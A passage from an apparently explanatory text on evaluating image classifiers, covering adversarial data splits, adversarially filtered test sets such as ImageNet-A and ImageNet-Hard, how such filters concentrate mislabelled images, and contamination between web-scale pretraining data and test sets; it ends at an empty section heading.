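The minority-label split is the hardest on three of the four collections. The classifier uses the same embeddings that determined the split, and in those embeddings a test image lies among training images of another class. If a cat's embedding is surrounded by those of dogs, and similar cats are also in the test set, a linear classifier will probably label it a dog, so this method comes close to choosing test images that the model gets wrong.

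The MMD split had little effect on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST but a large effect on CIFAR-100 and Pets. This may be because the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST samples have 1,200 images per class, while the other two have roughly 100. The library approximates the largest MMD by swapping images between the sets, and a limited number of swaps would change a small class much more than a large one. Results on text fit this explanation, since accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points on three collections with 600 or more examples per class. If the explanation is right, the 0.5-point effect on CIFAR-10 reflects an incomplete search, and a split with the largest possible MMD might be much harder.

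Larson and Shah's experiment on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, is evidence that an adversarial split can be hard even for classifiers that don't use the embeddings it was built from. They built the splits from CLIP embeddings but trained ResNet-50, which uses the image of the page, and LayoutLMv3, which also uses its text and layout, both in full.

| Split | Change for ResNet-50 | Change for LayoutLMv3 |
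|---|---|---|
| Random: balanced accuracy | 90.6% | 94.9% |
| Whole-cluster | −24.3 points | −14.9 points |
| Far-from-centre | −19.9 points | −11.9 points |
| Nearest neighbour of each test page in training | 0.0 points | −0.2 points |
| Most typical pages in the test set | +4.1 points | +2.1 points |

Both adversarial splits were much harder for both networks. Larson and Shah ran most of these splits only once, but repeated the whole-cluster split with three seeds. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 22.6 to 25.5 points across those runs, so the drop is far larger than the variation between them. The last two rows come from splits designed to be easy. Guaranteeing that every test page's nearest neighbour is in the training set made almost no difference, probably because a random split already does this for most pages.

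Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, found similar falls using a different distance measure. They used the class probabilities from a frozen network as each image's embedding. They then split the images to maximise the difference between the average probabilities of the training and test sets, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their algorithm also alternates between computing averages and reassigning images within each class, and it put 30% of the images in the training set.

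The table shows results for the best of 50 small networks, chosen by validation score. The score is the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, and a coin toss scores about 50.

| Task | Divergence | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 0.360 | 79.1 | 60.7 |
| Faked faces | 0.545 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Plant disease | 0.434 | 94.3 | 53.3 |
| Pneumonia | 0.142 | 91.4 | 81.2 |

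Developers can also make such a split milder by swapping some training images for random test images. In a version of the skin cancer split with 10% of the images in training, swapping a tenth of each class's training images lowered the divergence from 0.445 to 0.316, and swapping half lowered it to 0.069.

### Why a dissimilar test set need not be harder

The faked faces had the largest divergence, but the score for plant disease fell twice as far. The score for faked faces had less room to fall, since it started at 70.6 and ended no better than guessing. On the pneumonia images, the adversarial split was easier than the random one for some weak models. Networks trained on each image only once scored 52.6 on the random split and 53.3 on the adversarial one. The average of three such networks rose from 54.1 to 64.5.

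Larson and Shah give a clearer example from text. Their minimum-cut split of film-review sentences put mostly short sentences in the training set (7.2 words on average) and long ones in the test set (15.3 words). A partition classifier, the check from the previous section, told the two sets apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model did about equally well on short and long sentences. An image split could have the same result if it separated bright photographs from dark ones and the model's answers didn't depend on brightness.

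The theory behind the MMD split allows for this. Napoli and White cite a bound on the error on held-out images:

held-out error ≤ training error + MMD + λ

Here λ depends on how flexible the model is and on how well a single ideal model could do on both sets. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large MMD allows a large error but does not guarantee one.

When accuracy does fall, the test images may be harder to classify whatever the training set contained. Images are often isolated because they are blurred, cropped or oddly posed. Wecker and colleagues found a similar effect when they clustered film-review phrases into five folds. The average F1 score was 93.2, compared with 94.9 for random folds, but most of the gap came from one fold that scored 89.8. Its phrases were shorter than those in the other folds, and many were hard for people to classify too.

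Developers can separate difficulty from unfamiliarity by running cross-validation on random folds, with as much training data as in the adversarial split, so that each image is tested by a model trained on a random sample of the others. Suppose these models are right on 93% of all images but only 80% of those in the adversarial test set, and a model trained on the adversarial training set is right on 70% of that test set. Of the 23-point fall, 13 points come from harder images and 10 from gaps in the training set. Larson and Shah did not separate the two effects, so the falls they report include both.

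The encoder, the network that supplies the embeddings, determines which images count as similar, so the same method can produce different splits with different encoders. Developers who expect a particular change can choose features to match it. Napoli and White suggest colour features for stained tissue, and the background alone for wildlife photographs.

The number of clusters matters just as much. Larson and Shah normally used as many clusters as classes for the minority-label split. When they varied the number from 5 to 200, the fall in accuracy changed by a median of 15.9 points across 12 collections of images, text and sound. That is more than the total effect of some methods in the table. splytters' *API reference* notes that even with a fixed number of clusters, changing the random seed of a whole-cluster split can produce anything from nearly the same test set to one with almost no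 images in common. An accuracy on an adversarial split therefore means little unless the encoder, method, settings and seed are also reported.

### Should random splits be the default?

Language processing researchers have argued about this more directly than image researchers have. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) criticised comparing systems on a single fixed split that everyone uses. They worried that researchers would gradually fit their systems to its peculiarities, and that small differences on one test set might be due to chance.

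Gorman and Bedrick tested this on programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Six of the nine programs they selected still ran, and these ranked on the standard split as their publications had reported. Most comparisons gave the same result on 20 random splits. The exception was the Stanford tagger, which was significantly better than LAPOS on the standard split but on only one of the 20 random ones. With a re-annotated version of much of the same text, it was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 of the 20. They therefore recommend repeated random splits for comparing systems.

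Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits make systems look better than they are. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples of similar text, such as articles from another newspaper or tweets from the following day. The random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven tasks.

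They also tried two kinds of biased split. One tested on the longest sentences. The other, an adversarial split, picked a random example and tested on its nearest neighbours, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Scores on the adversarial splits were closer to those on new text, with a mean squared error of 0.011 compared with 0.030 for random splits, but they still overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks. In a task that involved detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, 71% fewer on adversarial splits and 45% fewer on new text.

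Søgaard and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should have several independently collected test sets, and that several biased splits are the next best option. The case for new test sets is stronger than the case for biased splits. Most of the advantage of adversarial splits over random ones comes from two of the seven tasks, which both use sentences from books. Without those two, the mean squared errors are about 0.004 for adversarial splits and 0.005 for random ones. The adversarial splits also underestimated performance on three tasks. Although Søgaard and colleagues call them worst-case splits, each was built around a random example and the scores are averages over five runs, so a more thorough search could probably have found harder ones.

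The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Repeated random splits help establish whether one system really beats another on a given kind of text, but they can't show how either system will do on a different kind. Gorman and Bedrick's own results hint at this problem, since scores were slightly higher on random splits than on the standard one. They think this is because random splits put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, for example, one training article contains "asbestos" fifteen times, while the test set contains it only once.

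Evidence from images supports the criticism of random splits. When Recht and colleagues re-split ImageNet, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy barely changed, but it fell by almost eight points on newly collected images. Whether adversarial splits predict such falls better than random splits depends on how different the new images are.

On RVL-CDIP, adversarial splits overestimated accuracy on new data, as they did in most of the language tasks. Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, collected 1,002 new documents that fit the collection's categories but are unrelated to tobacco. Many are recent, and most were created on a computer rather than scanned. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 59.8%, and the five other models they tested lost between 15 and 33 points. ResNet-50's balanced accuracy, which weights every category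 equally, was 61.5% on the new documents, 28.5 points below its original accuracy. Larson and Shah's adversarial splits had lowered its balanced accuracy by 19.9 and 24.3 points.

The comparison is rough because the new documents cover only 12 of the 16 categories and the researchers chose them to be different from the training data. Simulated scanner noise changed ResNet-50's accuracy on them by less than a point, so the lack of such noise probably wasn't the main problem. The network did worst on specifications, getting only about 9 of 61 right. Specifications is also the category where Larson and Leach found the largest share of duplicates. A network that had learned to recognise particular printed forms would do well on pages with those forms and badly on new ones. An adversarial split of the old collection can only test the network on forms from the same archive.

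On CIFAR-10, most adversarial splits seem to underestimate accuracy on new images. The best network in Recht and colleagues' study was only 3 points less accurate on them, whereas five of the six adversarial splits in the table lowered accuracy by 9 to 25 points. However, the models differ, and the new images were deliberately similar to the old ones, so a small drop is expected.

New test sets also differ from one another. In the Camelyon17 experiments, accuracy fell much further at one new hospital than at another. No single adversarial split could have predicted both results, which is a good reason to follow Søgaard and colleagues' advice to collect several test sets where possible.

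## What happens when test images are chosen by what models get wrong?

The adversarial splits in the previous section choose test images by their distance from the training images, but a distant image may still be easy. Adversarial filtering instead chooses images using models' answers. Some benchmark builders keep only the images that a chosen model gets wrong, while others remove images whose labels are too easy to predict. Both methods make the test harder, but they can also increase the share of mislabelled images, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

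### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the best-known test set of this kind, ImageNet-A, in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between two of them would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes and classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".
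2. They downloaded photographs of each class from several websites, mainly Flickr and iNaturalist, where users name the animals they have photographed.
3. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of every photograph. If the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class a probability above 15%, they deleted the photograph.
4. They allowed each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, at most 15 times.
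5. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them.

The team downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Keeping only those the networks got wrong left 8,925, and the cap on confusions reduced these to 1,452, from which the students picked 80. The finished set has 7,500 photographs across all categories.

Step 3 guarantees that the filtering networks score zero, however good they are, because it keeps only photographs they got wrong. A new ResNet-50 with the same design, trained from scratch, scored 2.2%, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 200 classes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, classifiers usually reach at least 90%.

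Other networks also did poorly on the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. DenseNet-121 scored about 2% and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. The best network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached 28.2%. They estimated that the graduate students were right about 90% of the time. If the other networks' mistakes had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, they would have done about as well on these photographs as on any others from the same websites, so the networks evidently shared many mistakes that people don't make.

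A network that scores 2% on the filtered test can still label most dragonfly photographs correctly, because the filter kept only 11% of them. Suppose a network labels 97% of the deleted photographs correctly and 2% of the kept ones. Its accuracy on the whole download is 0.89 × 97% + 0.11 × 2% = 86.6%. If a better network is right on 90% of the kept photographs and no better on the others, its overall accuracy is 96.2%, so a gain of 88 points on the kept photographs raises overall accuracy by less than 10 points.

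### How long does a filtered test stay hard?

Networks have since closed almost all of that gap. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), Peychev, Müller and colleagues tested 962 models on ImageNet-A, and 801 scored below 30%. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet scored close to zero on it. Above 80%, ImageNet-A scores rose quickly, mainly with the size of the network. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Haolin Guo ran 103 public classifiers on a random sample of 600 ImageNet-A photographs. The best scored 91.5%, about the same as the students.

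Within months, the best models could answer almost every question in a more recent test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that people find easy, 58% of which come with an image. It includes a question only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Question collection ended in late July 2026. In the November paper, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Sixteen of the 18 had come out after collection ended.

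Better models are one reason, and the mild filter is probably another. If five models each answer a question correctly 95% of the time and make 20 attempts between them, the chance that at least one attempt fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A question that is easy for every model will therefore often pass the filter. For ImageNet-A, by contrast, two networks each had to fail on all ten crops of a photograph, which is 20 failures out of 20.

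Kelly and colleagues restored some room for improvement by scoring more strictly instead of filtering again. Their questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly four times in a row. The best five models average 85.8% by this measure. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers given by all 18 models. The largest groups of these errors are misjudged positions and miscounted objects.

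### Hard images or wrong labels?

People who build a test set from images that models get wrong hope that those images are hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures how often they are mislabelled instead. Guo calls any rule that keeps the images a model gets wrong a "failure screen", and calls the images it keeps "survivors".

The study uses ImageNet's 50,000 validation images because two teams have relabelled all of them. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet, the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators marked every noticeable object. An original label counts as wrong if its class is not among the marked objects. For ReaL, the older relabelling, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The new labels let Guo apply any screen and count the wrong original labels among the images that passed it. The table uses 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels.

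| Screen | Images that survive | Survivors with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | 23.5% | 28% |
| At least 40 of 66 networks are wrong | 14.6% | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 are wrong | 11.5% | 42% |
| All 66 are wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

The increase follows from a short formula. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, f the share of all images that survive, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. Wrongly labelled survivors then make up πc of the collection, so their share θ among the survivors is

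θ = πc / f

When an image survives only if all 66 networks fail on it, θ is 61%, f is 3.8% and π is 11.1%. Solving for c gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%. A wrongly labelled image is therefore about 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one. About 1,160 of the roughly 5,550 wrongly labelled images survive, compared with about 740 of the 44,450 correctly labelled ones.

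Some of those 740 images are not hard either. A further 26% of the survivors have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a network may have named a different one. Only 204 images, 11% of the survivors, are the kind a screen is meant to find, with a single, correctly labelled object that all 66 networks got wrong.

The exact figures depend on which relabelling is right. ReImageNet and ReaL differ on 14% of the original labels. Under ReaL, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong overall, and 69% are wrong among the images that pass the strictest screen. Under both relabellings, the share of wrong labels rises each time a screen lets through half as many images, by a factor of about 1.4 under ReImageNet and 1.2 under ReaL.

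Guo also ranked the images by how much probability the networks gave to the original label, a common way to look for labels that need correcting. In a group of the lowest-ranked images as large as the group that passed the strictest screen, 58% had wrong labels. A strict screen thus finds mislabelled images about as well as a method designed to find them, but the builder then publishes those images as test images without correcting their labels.

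The problem is worse with more accurate networks because they get more of the correctly labelled images right, so wrong labels account for a larger share of their mistakes. Wrong labels cause 18% of AlexNet's mistakes on the validation images and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 networks.

Selecting images that models get wrong can concentrate label errors even in a dataset that has few of them. In CIFAR-10's test set, only 0.8% of the labels differ from the most common human answer. Guo's strictest screens, which used the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers, left 13 to 36 images, and about half of them had wrong labels.

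### Why ImageNet-Hard has more wrong labels than ImageNet-A

Two later benchmarks were also limited to images that models got wrong. ImageNet-Hard, from 2023, has 10,980 images from ImageNet and related collections. It includes an image only if CLIP mislabelled all 324 crops of it, taken at nine positions for each of 36 scales. ImageNet-D, from 2024, has computer-generated images that four models all got wrong. Guo applied the selection rules of all three benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images, then checked the labels in two of the published benchmarks.

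| Benchmark | Validation images that survive its rule | Wrong labels among them | Wrong labels in the published set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | 10.8% | 41% | not checked |
| ImageNet-Hard | 3.3% | 54% | 32% of its ImageNet images |
| ImageNet-A | 2.3% | 24% | 10% |

The middle columns describe the rules, not the published benchmarks, whose builders started from other images and removed some by hand. The share of wrong labels among ImageNet-D's generated images, for instance, may be far below 41%, or above it.

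Guo matched 5,646 of ImageNet-Hard's images to ImageNet's validation set and looked up their contents in ReImageNet. Of the 5,464 that its annotators were sure about, 32% show none of the classes that ImageNet-Hard accepts as answers. ImageNet-Hard's builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. The labels on images from other sources may be worse. One volunteer, who saw no model's answers, judged 41% of them wrong, counting only the images clear enough to judge.

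The same volunteer checked 200 photographs from ImageNet-A and couldn't decide whether 60 of the labels were right. Of the rest, the volunteer judged 10% wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%), which is no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The estimate is rough because it relies on one person and leaves out the undecided labels. With those included, the share would be 7% if they were all right and 37% if they were all wrong.

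ImageNet-A probably has fewer wrong labels because its builders chose distinct classes and checked the photographs by hand. In ImageNet's validation set, 6.5% of the labels in ImageNet-A's 200 classes are wrong. Limiting the answers to these classes also makes the screen look stricter than it is. With the limit, 2.3% of the images survive, compared with 6.9% when all 1,000 classes are allowed. The share of wrong labels is nearly the same, at 24% with the limit and 28% without it, because the limit removes confusions with the other 800 classes, which are about as common for correctly labeled images as for mislabeled ones.

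The 24% comes from applying the rule without any check by hand. The students accepted only 80 of 1,452 dragonfly photographs, so they presumably threw out most of the wrong labels. Nobody can be sure how many, because their photographs came from other websites and may already have had better labels.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that named every object correctly would score about 90%. The best classifier's 91.5% is therefore close to the highest score ImageNet-A can reliably measure.

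### What do corrected labels change?

Wrong labels can raise a model's score as well as lower it, because they reward some wrong answers. Guo rescored the models on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images in two ways. The lenient way accepts the original label and any class that ReImageNet's annotators found in the image. This raises the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. The strict way accepts only the classes that the annotators found, and leaves out images that contain no ImageNet class. On the remaining images, the same model's score rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

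The strict score barely moves because two large changes cancel out. The model gains credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong and loses credit for 13% of those previously marked right, where it had matched an incorrect benchmark label.

The order of the models changes little. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, is 0.93 between the original and strict rankings. No model in the top ten moves by more than two places. The original scores can therefore still help readers compare classifiers, even though a third of the images have no correct label. The label errors matter more to someone studying the models' failures, because about half of the best model's original errors are on images with no correct label.

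### Removing what is too predictable

Another filtering algorithm, AFLite, removes examples whose labels simple classifiers can predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They wanted to remove examples that a model can solve with a shortcut, such as a typical background or pose, without having to guess the shortcuts in advance.

For ImageNet, AFLite works as follows:

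1. Train a network on a fifth of the training images, set those images aside, and use the network to compute an embedding of every other image.
2. Divide the remaining images at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings of one part and let it label the other. Repeat this with many random divisions.
3. Give each image a predictability score, the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly when it was not in their training part.
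4. Remove a batch of images with the highest scores, provided the scores are above a threshold.
5. Start again from step 2 with the images that are left, until the collection reaches its target size or too few images pass the threshold.

Repeating the filtering matters because removing some images changes how predictable the others are. In a language task, a strong network scored 72.1% on the test produced by a single round with one model, and 62.6% on the test produced by the repeated version.

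Le Bras and colleagues stopped filtering when 40% of ImageNet was left. They then trained networks on all the images, on a random 40%, and on the 40% left after filtering. They tested the first two groups of networks on the ordinary validation set and the third on a filtered one.

| Network | All images | Random 40% | Filtered 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
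| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |

EfficientNet-B7 lost 20.9 points. Based on the random 40% control, 5.6 of those points come from having fewer training images, and the other 15.3 come from which images are left. A shift between training and test images doesn't explain those 15.3 points, because the filter treats both sets alike. Accuracy on a random split can therefore be 79% or 64% with the same number of training images, depending on how many easy pictures the collection contains.

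The images that AFLite kept are more varied. Among the monarch butterflies, for example, it kept a cocoon and removed many similar pictures of the adult insect. Training on the filtered images helped somewhat compared with training on a random selection of the same size, but training on the full collection worked much better. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A after training on the filtered 40%, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on everything.

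AFLite also removes examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, filtering reduced the strongest network's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%, but it also reduced human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a limitation of any method that uses a model to find bias. A clear photograph of a butterfly is easy to label because it looks like a butterfly, and a test without such photographs is a poor measure of accuracy in ordinary use.

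### Is the test fair to the model that built it?

Choosing test images that a model gets wrong tends to lower that model's rank on the resulting benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that ResNet-50, which was used to filter ImageNet-A, ranks last of 103 classifiers on it. The version of CLIP used to select ImageNet-Hard ranks last on the paper's sample from that benchmark. Both models rank below AlexNet, which is far less accurate on ordinary photographs. Correcting the labels moves CLIP up by only a few places.

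In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether filtering a test with one model also hurts related models. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test examples of four language tasks, using each of 18 pretrained networks in turn as the filter. They then ranked separately fine-tuned versions of all 18 on each filtered test. When the filter came from the same pretrained network, no model rose in the ranking, and all dropped several places except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

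Stronger filters also scrambled the ranking of the other models. On MNLI, another sentence-pair task with three possible answers, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full test. After the strongest network had filtered the test, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. With scores so close together, a few examples could move a model by several places.

Five annotators had labelled each example, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed on the examples that survived. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell how many of these were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Guo's results for images suggest that mislabelling accounts for a good part of them.

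AFLite's ImageNet experiment shows no such penalty. EfficientNet-B7 supplied the embeddings and still came first of eight networks on the filtered images. It also lost the fewest points compared with training on a random 40%, and the order of the eight networks is the same in both columns. This may be because every network was trained anew on the filtered images, whereas Phang and colleagues' models shared pretrained parameters with their filter. It may also be because AFLite filters images using simple classifiers rather than the finished network's mistakes.

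Models can also score higher on a test they helped to build. To correct labels outside ImageNet's validation set, Guo used three classifiers to suggest alternative classes and two vision-language models to choose among them. The corrections raised the three classifiers' scores by 9.6 points on average, slightly more than the 8.7 points for other top models.

### Questions that need no image

Many current tests consist of questions about images or videos, and a model can sometimes answer from the text alone. In VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the object-counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, which uses still images, books are the closer of two objects in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

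The usual way to check whether questions can be answered from their text alone is to run a model without the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this misses patterns a model could learn. They ran five-fold cross-validation on each benchmark's questions and answers with a text-only language model, so each question was scored by a model that had not trained on it. The gain over the same model without this training measures how much the wording helps a model guess the answers.

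The text-only model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100 on VSI-Bench and by 13.1 points on CV-Bench. Questions about the same room could leak information between folds, but keeping them in the same fold reduced the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

On MMMU, a benchmark of questions that require specialist knowledge, the text-only model did not improve. But GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the image, probably because it had learned many of the answers in training. A benchmark designer needs both checks to tell whether models can answer without the image because of prior knowledge or because of patterns in the answers.

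Brown and colleagues then wrote rules for each question type to remove questions with predictable answers. These rules cut 54% of VSI-Bench. The table shows the results for a video model they had fine-tuned on similar questions.

| Test | Score without the video | Score with the video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 32.0 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
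| Random removal of 54% | | | 12.4 |

Any smaller test gives a somewhat different gap, so the wider gap has to be compared with the gap after random removal. Since random removal left the average gap unchanged, the wider gap must come from the choice of questions. An automatic version repeatedly removed the most predictable questions and measured the rest again, and it reached gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 at the same rate of removal. On MMMU, where the audit had found nothing to remove, the automatic version changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range for random removals.

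The debiased test still has flaws. Without the video, the same video model scored 20.3 on it before fine-tuning and 32.0 after, so some patterns remain for a model to learn. The rules also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Part of any difference between scores on the two versions therefore comes from the new mix. Brown and colleagues released the debiased set as a separate test, not a replacement.

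### When is a filter worth using?

The best reason to filter test images this way is that models can score well on an ordinary test set by using shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks strongly associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and dumpsters with garbage trucks. ImageNet-A contains many photographs where these associations lead to the wrong answer.

ImageNet-A also showed that some training methods help less than they seem to. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks makes networks much better at recognising artificially damaged images, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. Changes to the network's design helped far more. Two networks that both score above 90% on easy photographs may differ by 20 points on ImageNet-A.

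The fewer examples a filter keeps, the more it can raise the share of wrong labels. Because c can't exceed 1, the formula θ = πc / f limits that share to π / f. A filter that keeps 46% of a test, as in VSI-Bench-Debiased, can multiply the share of wrong labels by at most about 2.2. One that keeps 3.8% could multiply it by up to 26, although the actual factor in Guo's experiment was 5.5. Removing the most predictable half of a test is much safer than keeping only the few examples that every model fails.

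Test builders who want the hardest images can still check the labels afterwards. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong and kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both relabellings. The 36 classifiers not used in the screen averaged 79% accuracy on all validation images, 22% on the screened ones and 44% on the checked ones. The checked images are still much harder than average, so the screen found hard images as well as mislabelled ones.

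Few images pass the check, however. At 44% accuracy on 444 images, the standard error is 2.4 points, which is small enough to separate strong classifiers from weak ones but often too large to separate close competitors. Only 41 images from the strictest screen, which kept those that all 66 networks got wrong, passed the check. A score of 25% on those 41 has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so building a correctly labelled test this hard requires a far larger starting collection than ImageNet's validation set.

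## Is a held-out image still new to a model pretrained on the web?

Holding an image out of the training set makes it new to a model only if the model was trained on no other images. Most current image models start from a network pretrained on a huge number of web images, and many test images have been on the web for years. A developer can split ImageNet carefully and still test on a photograph from the pretraining data.

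The split may not matter for CLIP. After pretraining on pictures and captions, CLIP can label images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Developers write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the one that best fits the image. This requires no training images from the benchmark, so dividing the benchmark differently can't change which images the model was trained on.

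Contamination is overlap between a model's pretraining data and a test set. The pretraining data may contain exact copies of test images, near-copies (here including other shots from the same series), or other images in the same style. For example, pencil sketches may be unfamiliar to a model trained on photographs, but not to one trained on millions of drawings.

### How much do copies add?

When Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, they ran a duplicate detector on 35 test sets. They divided each set into images with a match among CLIP's 400 million pretraining images and "clean" images without one. They estimated how much the duplicates inflated accuracy by subtracting the accuracy on the clean images from the accuracy on the whole set.

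The median overlap with CLIP's training data was 2.2%, and nine test sets had none. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. Country211 had the largest overlap, 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. These gains imply that CLIP was more accurate on images with a copy in its training data than on those without, by about 5 points in Birdsnap and 1 point in Country211. The task in Country211 is to identify where a photograph was taken, and the captions of the copies often didn't mention the place, so having seen the picture helped little.

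Radford and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in this analysis. They couldn't check how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million images, and the matched images may differ in difficulty from the clean ones. In one video collection, many of the matched images were black frames between scenes, and accuracy was about 20 points lower on the matched images than on the clean ones. Still, *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) had reached a similar result by deleting copies before training. Removing fewer than 50,000 images from a pretraining set of 300 million caused no drastic change in accuracy.

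A later audit found a larger advantage on the copied images. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for near-copies of ImageNet's validation images. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, scored 67.7% on the 2,281 validation images with a near-copy in LAION and 53.5% on the rest. Because those images make up under 5% of the validation set, they raised the overall score only from 53.5% to 54.2%.

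Some of the 14-point difference may not come from memory. Photographs that people repost may be clearer or more typical than others, and Ramos and colleagues compared them only with a random selection of the same size. A model not trained on LAION would have been a better control.

The overlap can also be tiny. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) checked 25,417 test images against its web-scale training data. An automated search found 1,195 possible matching pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping test images. Removing them changed the average retrieval scores of three models by at most 0.02 points each.

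### Removing look-alikes from the pretraining data

To measure how much a model gained from pretraining images that merely resemble the test images, researchers have to remove those images from the pretraining data and train the model again. Deleting copies from the test set doesn't measure this gain.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for six ImageNet test sets in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. Two of the sets, ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), contain mostly artwork and were meant to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. However, LAION has near-copies of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set has near-copies of 18.

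The team removed duplicates from LAION, which left 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they used CLIP embeddings to find the most similar ImageNet training image. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that ImageNet image was. As a result, the test set was no closer to the remaining LAION images than to ImageNet's training images. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on each pruned collection.

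| Look-alikes removed for | Images removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet validation | 0.4 million | 68.6% | 49.6% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing images that resemble ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. Copies alone can explain little of this drop. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a copy in LAION, compared with about 49% of all sketches, but only 3.1% of the sketches had a copy, so that advantage adds about 0.6 points to overall accuracy.

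The pruned model still scored 44.8%, far above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity between training and test images was not the main reason for CLIP's success, and suggested that the scale and diversity of its data mattered more. But their rule removed a sketch only if it closely resembled a test image, so a model with no close match for a sketched dog could still learn from sketches of cats, chairs and boats.

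### Removing a whole style

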